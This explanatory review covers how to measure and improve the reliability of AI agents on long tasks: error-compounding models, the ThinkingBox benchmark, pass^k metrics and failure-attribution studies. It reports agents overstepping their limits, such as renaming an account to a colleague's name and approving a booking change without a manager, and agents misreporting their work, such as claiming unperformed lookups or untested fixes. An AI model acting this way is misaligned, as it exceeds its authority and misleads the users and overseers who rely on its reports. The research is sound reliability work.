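# Verification and consensus methods for making AI agents reliable on long tasks

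## Why agents fail on long tasks and what checking can change

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, receives the result, and chooses again. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores state and schedules checks. Companies and researchers now give agents tasks that take hundreds or thousands of actions, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything after it. Verification methods use a rule, a test or another model to look for mistakes. Consensus methods collect several answers to the same question and judge them by how much they agree.

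*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. When the run ended, it had not copied the repository, and its account was still named "Alex Turner".

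A step is one action and its observed result. A trajectory is the full record of steps, and an attempt, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete run at a task. This attempt contained 98 agent actions, but only two, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Step counts are therefore a poor guide to how demanding a task is, and repeated failures can also stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping state, respecting dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions.

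Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose parts break, names three stages of such a breakdown. In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the delivered service departs from the correct one. In the chat run, Wang and colleagues trace the origin to the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The error that kept the run stuck was a false entry in the agent's working state, which recorded that Alex had received the question. The failure was the missing server. A check can act between fault and error or between error and failure. This run had opportunities for both, because two of the agent's own observations contained the evidence, and it used neither.

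### The compounding formula

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and no later step repairs a wrong one, an agent completes all s steps correctly with probability p^s. At p = 0.99, its chance of success is about 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate t, which is ln t / ln p steps. For a 50% chance of success, this is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. The paper concludes that when accuracy is already high, cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so gains that look trivial on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. But a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 steps still requires an error rate of no more than about one in 9,500 steps.

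The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much checking helps. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a step or a result, and a language model used this way is called a judge. A verifier can accept something wrong (a miss) or reject something right (a false alarm). Suppose each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, the verifier misses one error in ten, and the harness repairs every error the verifier catches. The error rate per step then drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores false alarms and assumes that every repair works.

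It also assumes, as the formula does, that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent does not repair its own mistakes. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, and the violations do not all bias the result in the same direction.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant. To measure execution separately from planning, they supplied the plan and all the knowledge it required. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total.

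Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion were each run 100 times on a task that required looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. They were told to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have been 86% after 15 turns. The models had almost no trouble over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but they struggled when they also had to keep a total up to date.

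Accuracy could fall over a long task because the context grows or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting value even with an error-free record, so length does some harm. It dropped further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They tentatively suggest that it occurs because training rewards a model for producing the likeliest continuation of its context, which after a string of errors may well be another error. Larger models coped better with length, and those above 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record. But they still became less accurate as the share of planted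 errors increased.

Developers train thinking models by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before they answer. One such model, Qwen3 with thinking switched on, kept its accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because its reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context helped the non-thinking models, but only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

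Other remedies helped less. When the researchers asked models to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma3 improved early but ran out of context sooner, and the thinking models made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Majority voting over parallel samples improved Gemma3 12B only marginally.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest non-thinking models managed no more than six. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

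Keeping a running total is very different from office work, and the researchers acknowledge that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. They also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because whether a single step is correct on such tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

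Later work suggests that the problem is smaller in newer models but still present. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the context, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked the question again. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with a thinking budget, dropped by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. The tests repeated questions without tool feedback, so they show that wrong context still lowers performance, but not how often it makes an agent's run fail.

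The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found that a written counter, which the model raises by one at each step, stays correct where the running total fails. Updating the total requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each time.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional worlds in which events must follow from one another through several stages. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra's score was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model inside OpenAI's Codex CLI harness showed the smallest decline of the systems compared. Longer sequences may also be harder for other reasons, so such a decline is weak evidence for compounding errors in particular. The difference between the two GPT-6 Astra results is more informative because they came from the same model in different harnesses.

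### Errors that cluster

A harness can prevent self-conditioning by removing the history of earlier steps from the model's context. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) did this with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. A separate model call made each move, and its prompt contained the winning strategy and the current position but no earlier moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few hard moves it exceeded 50%, for OpenAI's o4-mini from n = 12 and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15. With isolated moves and no other help, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles at n = 11 and none at n = 12.

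Average accuracy hides this. Suppose that in the puzzle with n = 12, which takes 168 moves, the model gets 166 of the moves right 99.99% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 98.9%, from which the formula predicts a 16% chance of solving the puzzle, but the true chance is 1%. For a given average, the chance of solving the puzzle is always lower when accuracy varies between moves. In the actual tests, the model also tended to make the same wrong move every time it tried a hard move, and different models had largely different hard moves.

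Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that makes a model's errors depend on one another. Current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to weigh the earlier tokens (word pieces or digits) relevant to the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that attention is always slightly inaccurate and gives some weight to irrelevant tokens. These small inaccuracies add up along the context, and the model outputs a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Because the model's parameters stay fixed throughout a run, an inaccuracy in how it represents an early token adds to the sum at every later token, so errors at different positions are correlated.

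They treat the largest deviation in a run as a sum of independent, normally distributed parts in q directions, where q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. The variance grows with the square of the task's length c, and a noise rate r sets its size. Accuracy is the probability that the deviation stays under the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. For q = 2 this reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001 and a suitable p, the threshold model and the compounding formula both give 63% at length 100. At length 50 the threshold model gives 98% and the compounding formula 80%. At length 200 they give 22% and 40%. The threshold model stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls steeply, so good results on short tasks are a poor basis for predicting results on longer ones.

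Raju and Netrapalli tested this formula on about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted well in almost every case, while one that assumed an independent error rate per token did not. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, perhaps because the model changes its method depending on the length of the numbers. When the prompt forced the model to use one method, the formula fitted again. All eight tasks are repetitive and have a single right answer, and nobody has shown that the same two parameters describe an agent that uses tools.

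Tasks differ from one another, as steps do, which has made it hard to tell whether the error rate changes during a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed data from METR, a research organisation that relates agents' success to the time people need for the same task. A model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because a curve with a falling failure rate fitted better.

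Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such a curve cannot establish whether the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose p stays constant within each task, at 0.999 for half of the tasks and 0.981 for the other half. The average is 0.99, but over 1,000 steps the mixed set yields 18% success, against 0.004% from the formula. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because the easy tasks account for nearly all the successes. Zhao instead compared how often one run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the comparison suggested that the failure rate rises within a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The inference also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with these data, for example that difficulty has the same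 spread among short and long tasks, so whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task remains open.

### Repair, and where a check can act

Assuming that errors are never repaired is too pessimistic. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models often reach the right answer after a detected failure in their reasoning, on some tasks at two to three times the rate of ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a test that rewards pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often. These tasks are single questions, where a model can freely change course. An agent also has to notice the mistake and be able to undo its effects. In the chat run, restoring the agent's own state would have left the account renamed.

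Designers of early computers faced a similar problem with unreliable parts. In 1956 John von Neumann described how to build a reliable machine from such parts by carrying each signal on many parallel lines and using a majority vote at every stage to correct the lines that had gone wrong. The method requires parts that fail rarely enough and independently of one another. Voting among samples from a language model applies the same idea, and one system used it to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi. But samples from one model can share an error, so their failures may not be independent.

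In the chat run, a rule in the harness could have blocked the renaming before it happened, because the task gave the agent no authority to edit the user directory. Only a check that runs before the action can prevent an irreversible outside effect.

After a step, the harness can compare what happened with what the agent intended. Comparing the message's recipient with the name Alex Turner would have exposed the wrong address immediately, before 81 turns of waiting. These checks can help a lot because, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. Correcting an error early also keeps it out of the context that later steps depend on.

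Voting samples an agent's next action several times and takes the most frequent one. It doesn't require a definition of a correct action, which makes it attractive where nobody can write a test. It fails when most samples share the same error. If eight out of ten wrongly propose renaming an account, the agent will rename it.

A check on the finished result would have tested whether the repository had been copied and the server was running. Such a check is easy to write and, in this case, hard to pass without doing the task, but it runs only after all 98 actions. It would also have passed a run that renamed the account but still started the server.

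## How to measure whether an agent is reliable

Measuring an agent's reliability means defining success, running the agent many times and counting how often it succeeds. The definition of success matters because an agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did.

### Grading what the agent changed

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks a hotel's support agent for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

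ThinkingBox is a sandbox, an isolated copy of a company's systems in which an agent can act without real consequences. Its benchmark contains 507 tasks at five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Every attempt starts with the same records and tools. A second language model plays the customer or employee and gives details only when the agent asks for them. When the conversation ends, the test software compares the database with the one a correct attempt would have left. The attempt fails if any change is missing or extra.

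The agent can reach the right state through any sequence of tool calls. A test that prescribed their order would reject an agent that read the support ticket before the booking, or that repeated a lookup after a network error. Some requirements, such as telling the traveller that the hotel cannot guarantee a quiet room, don't change the database, so for 30 of the 507 tasks a judge also answers a yes-or-no question about the final message.

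*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanies the benchmark, shows how misleading weaker signs of success are. In 85% of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly, with a closing message that asked no further question. In 67% of the failed attempts, it had also changed at least one record and received no explicit error from its last tool call. In one failure, an insurance customer wanted more time to pay $210. The agent looked up her history, which showed two extensions in the past twelve months, the most that company policy allowed. It granted a third and told her the matter was settled. All its changes to the records went through without an error.

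In 43% of the failed attempts, the agent left behind an unintended change. A grader therefore has to check records the agent wasn't asked to edit, as well as the one it was.

Grading by final state still requires someone to judge what the right state is. In another ThinkingBox task, a customer asks for an update on a ticket about a missing package. The agent correctly reports the ticket's status but fails because it doesn't put the ticket on hold, which company policy requires while the carrier investigates. Li and colleagues left out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, though real support work includes them. On the 477 tasks without a judge, an agent still passes if it makes the right change but misdescribes it to the customer, or if it cheats without leaving a trace in the records.

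The simulated customer also makes errors. Two language-model judges checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as contradicting the available facts or adding something important to them. Human reviewers checked a sample of these flags and confirmed only about half, so the true rate may be lower. An agent could still fail some attempts because the simulated customer invented a detail.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

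Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability θ on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k and pass^k = θ^k

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate θ, usually written pass@1. The gap between them widens quickly as k grows. At θ = 0.9, pass@8 is above 99.99% and pass^8 is 43%.

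Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest, such as programming with a thorough set of tests. It is a poor guide for an agent that issues refunds, because each failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person. ThinkingBox resets the database between attempts, which a real company cannot do.

Nobody knows θ, so a tester runs the task n times, counts c successes and estimates pass^k as

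C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 8, the fraction is 43,758 / 125,970, or 35%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The formula with C(c, k) is correct on average. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power, which here gives 0.9^8 = 43%, produces an estimate that is too high on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises it by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

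The tester must apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent's average success rate is 90%. If all tasks are equally hard, pass^8 is 43%. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or 58%. For a given average, pass^k is therefore higher when tasks vary in difficulty. Variation between the steps of a single task has the opposite effect, lowering the chance of finishing it.

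The measures can give very different results for the same model. Microsoft ran GPT-5.4 on each ThinkingBox task 20 times, and its average success rate was 65%. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks and all 20 times on 25%.

Li and colleagues later extended the evaluation to 18 models. Their published pass^20 values are hard to compare, because they raised observed rates to the 20th power. They chose this method because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so barely separates weak models. It lifts GPT-5.4 from 25% to 31%. The value for Claude Opus 5, however, is exactly 241/507, which suggests that it came from the unbiased formula. Counting the tasks that a model passed in all 20 attempts avoids the problem:

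| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate, but Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. A company that could work out which tasks Astra always passes could give it those tasks and keep the rest for its staff. Repeated attempts would help Kimi-K3 more, if a verifier could pick out the good ones, because it failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, compared with 147 for Astra.

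Training can raise repeated success much faster than average success. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the switch without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. Microsoft then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, with the final-state check as the reward. After 50 training steps, the model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it always passed rose from 38 to 107, while Li and colleagues report that its average rose nine percentage points, to 60.8%. The training used the same sandbox and the same kind of check as the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

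### Reliability beyond repeated success

An agent can also be unreliable because it reacts badly to a rephrased request, or because nobody can tell in advance when it will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics. A 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, explains each dimension. Consistency means that repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome and take a similar course. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the wording, the data format or the behaviour of the tools changes. Predictability is whether the agent is right when it is confident. Safety covers both how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results, since most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

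Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The benchmarks were GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that require tools, and the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *Key Findings*, published on the group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), covers 24 months of model development. Accuracy climbed steadily over that period, while reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and hardly at all on open-ended tasks.

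The results differ considerably between dimensions. Across attempts at the same task, agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders, and they used very different amounts of computation. Most agents coped well when a tool failed. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced some models' performance much more than others', which matters because users phrase the same request in different ways.

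Predictability has two parts: calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which is how well that confidence separates likely successes from likely failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which tasks to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has worsened in some cases. A harness that sends only low-confidence work to a person depends on discrimination, so better calibration alone will not make it safer.

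HAL also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always choose the same one. High consistency is only useful alongside high accuracy, because an agent that fails every time is also perfectly consistent.

The ThinkingBox results complicate the finding that reliability lags behind capability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released after Rabanser and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, passed far more tasks in every run than GPT-5.4 did, although neither had a much higher average pass rate. Not all new models improved in this way, since Kimi-K3 did not. The evidence also comes from one benchmark of structured office tasks, the kind of setting in which HAL found the larger gains.

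### Reliability and the length of the task

METR's time horizons relate reliability to task length. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

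If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Opus 4.5 that would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 80% horizon. Someone who knows only the 50% horizon can therefore badly overestimate the length of tasks that a model can do fairly dependably. The estimates are also imprecise, as METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR has since released newer data, so these values illustrate the gap between the two horizons but do not describe current models.

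Even an 80% horizon is an average over different tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of half an hour may succeed four times in five on every half-hour task, or always succeed on four-fifths of them and always fail on the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that agents in production need to succeed consistently over repeated attempts at tasks of varying duration, which requires measuring both consistency across attempts and success across task durations.

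### How many attempts a claim needs

An agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of completing a task 20 times without a failure, so 20 straight successes are only weak evidence that an agent's success rate is higher than 95%. To claim a success rate of at least r with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see n attempts without a failure, where n is large enough that an agent with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of succeeding every time. This requires r^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r.

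At 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 attempts without a failure to support a claim that an agent is at least 99% reliable. A claim of 90% needs 29, and one of 99.9% needs 2,995. Twenty attempts without a failure support only a claim of at least 86%. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs 473 attempts to support the 99% claim.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated calls to a model are not always independent. In a side experiment on 164 short programming tasks, Li and colleagues asked each model for five solutions per task. Claude Opus 4.6 returned five identical programs on 122 tasks, while OpenAI's models did so on at most 16. The researchers could not verify the settings used for the Claude runs and advise caution. Five identical answers may show that a system is stable, or they may only reflect a setting that suppresses variation and could change in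 a later deployment.

The 299 attempts also have to resemble the work in question. If they all repeat one task, they support a claim about that task and no other. For an average over M tasks with N attempts each, Li and colleagues give the variance as

(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and w is the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance within a task. GPT-5.4's published standard error of 1.6 percentage points implies that τ² is roughly 0.13 and w roughly 0.10. With one attempt per task, the standard error would have been 2.1 points. Twenty times as many attempts lowered it by only half a point, and further repetition would hardly lower it at all, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. A tester who wants a better estimate of the average should add tasks. Repeated attempts are needed for pass^k.

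Some tasks need more attempts than others. *Don't Pass@𝑘* proposes a Bayesian method in which testers watch the uncertainty interval as results come in and add attempts only where it is still too wide. In simulations with known success rates, the method reached the correct ranking with fewer attempts than pass@k.

### Whether a new check helped

Suppose adding a check to an agent raises its benchmark average from 65% to 67%. If the two versions ran on separate sets of tasks, each as large as ThinkingBox, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Running both versions on the same tasks removes most of this noise. With 20 attempts per task and the variances above, the margin of error on the difference for those tasks shrinks to about one point.

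Li and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their programming experiment. They gave eight models a tool for running Python code and told them to test each solution before submitting it. The models already solved more than 90% of the tasks, so there was little room to improve. Average success changed by between −1.0 and +1.7 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero only for o3-pro. If there were no real effect, the chance of at least one such result in eight independent comparisons would be about one in three. o3-pro also used the tool in only 25 of its 820 attempts, so any gain may have come from the new instruction.

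The average success rate can hide how a check affects individual tasks, whether or not it shows a reliable difference. Suppose a check raises success on 50 tasks from 80% to 100%, but its false alarms block 10 tasks on which the agent used to succeed every time. The average stays the same, even though the agent can no longer do those 10 tasks and pass^20, the chance of succeeding on all 20 of 20 attempts, rises from about 1% to 100% on the other 50. A tester therefore has to compare results task by task, and record each of the check's verdicts beside the final state to identify its misses and false alarms.

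The mix of tasks can also decide which agent looks better. Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.4 by one point on ThinkingBox overall but trails it by 18 points on hotel bookings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends separating the variance due to the agent from the variance due to particular combinations of agent and task, since an apparent difference between agents may only reflect the latter. Similarly, if a check is tested with only one model on one benchmark, its apparent benefit may only reflect that combination. The check also uses extra computation, which the unchecked agent could have used for another attempt.

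## How to find where errors enter a long task

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not where in the run it went wrong. Someone deciding where to put a check therefore has to read failed trajectories. In each one, the reader looks for the earliest wrong state that led to the failure, traces how it carried through later steps, notes what in the record contradicted it, and works out which check could have detected it.

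### Reading one failed run

The first mistake in a log is often harmless, because agents repair many of their own errors. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators therefore mark every failure, including those the agent later recovers from, and then pick the earliest one it never recovers from.

The run in which an agent renamed its own account illustrates the rest of the procedure. It comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, and the agent used Amazon's Nova Pro model. The benchmark's paper describes the agent as renaming another user, but Wang and colleagues checked the released log and found that it had renamed itself. The log is therefore worth reading even when a summary exists.

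The agent's second browser action opened the user administration page. Seven actions later, it had given its own account the name and username of Alex Turner, the colleague it was supposed to ask. The error began when the agent decided to rename the account.

The agent then guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches. When these failed, it opened a direct message to Mike Chen and greeted him as Alex. That message created the false belief that kept the agent waiting for 81 turns. The link between the renaming and the misdirected message is less certain, because the log records only that the renaming came first. Wang and colleagues mark each link in such a chain as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesised. This link remains hypothesised until someone re-runs the agent without the renaming.

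Two observations contradicted the agent. The directory now listed two users called Alex Turner, and the header of the chat showed the wrong recipient.

A rule against editing the directory would have prevented the renaming, and comparing recipients would have exposed the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues add a stall rule, which triggers a call for help after a set number of identical waiting turns. A limit of five would have ended the wait 76 turns earlier, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

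### What public collections of failures record

Reading logs this way is slow, so researchers have published collections of failed runs with labels. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. The tasks are questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web research tasks. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure, the decisive step and the reason.

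A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Where several steps qualify, the label takes the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to be correct. Read strictly, this definition can select a mistake that the agents later repaired, because all the steps after t are also correct in τ⁽ᵗ⁾.

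Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and applying the definition. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports how often people agree on such a task. Three annotators with software backgrounds, who had practised on labelled examples, looked for the earliest point in a run where a repair could take effect. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%.

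Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 150 traces to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes such as repeating steps, stopping too early and verifying incorrectly. Their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, also provides more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Wang and colleagues note that a language model assigned the labels in the full collection.

A MAST label describes a symptom and may not show what a check should have examined. In one MAST trace, a system called HyperAgent was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that stopped users from operating parts of a chart. One agent ran a test script, which opened an interactive window and printed only a message about fonts. The agent reported that the bug was fixed, then added that its output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the fix tested and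 ended the task. MAST labels this run as disobeying a role and withholding information. Those labels don't show that the planning agent accepted an example as a test result when it received the other agent's report. A check at that handoff could have caught the error by requiring a test record for every claim that something had been tested.

Both kinds of label also omit failures of the harness. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of all 184 Who&When runs and found that a model provider's content filter had ended 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. The filter rejected the orchestrator's request for a progress update. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The Who&When labels attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four of the 25 and to another agent, usually the one browsing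 the web, in the other 21. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but a developer who relied on the labels would not learn that the filter had ended the run.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues applied their procedure to 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from MAST. In the Who&When runs, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through the run. The wrong final output, or the end of the run if there was none, came a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one run 126 steps later.

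In 42% of the 95 runs, the error began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up. It might report the result of a lookup it had never performed, or pass a placeholder to a tool that then reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Errors in the remaining runs began with faulty handoffs, tool problems, defective task descriptions or, in one case, a fault in the environment. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for made-up information.

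In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. No agent acted on the evidence in 88% of the 68 runs. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in discussions, where agents may receive a correction or new evidence and still not change their final answer.

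An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. When agents replanned, they typically changed the next action without revising the belief behind it, so they soon fell back into the same loop.

These results are limited evidence about recovery because the sample contains only failed runs. If a response had removed the wrong state, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Also, in 16 of the sample's 29 Magentic-One runs, the harness supplied the final answer after a crash that may have cut some recoveries short.

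### Which checks could have seen the errors

For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded every kind of check that would have observed the error and been able to act on it, and chose the most direct one. More than one kind of check can qualify for the same run, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Check | What it does | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
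| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking the environment | Compares a belief with the actual system before the agent acts on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stops or escalates a run that is going nowhere | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance | Requires a source for every stored claim | 36 (38%) | 20 |
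| Human review | Shows a person the proposed action and the evidence | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Applies fixed rules to each action | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | Run the result against expected behaviour | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | Enforces ownership and handoffs between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Information-flow separation | Keeps untrusted data from triggering actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
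| Checkpoint | Restores a saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The judge's 74% follows almost directly from the 72% of runs that contained contradicting evidence. It assumes that a judge would notice and understand the evidence, which is generous, given that the best automatic method Zhang and colleagues tested found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. A provenance check would have reached about half as many runs, but it was the most direct check more often than any other, mainly because of the invented facts. It is also easier to apply, since software can reject a claim with no source without checking whether the claim is true.

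Nobody re-ran the agents with these checks in place, so "would have reached" is a judgement based on a log, not a measured effect. The table also includes only failed runs, so it has no data on false alarms. A strict task contract might have reached two-thirds of the failures but also blocked many good runs.

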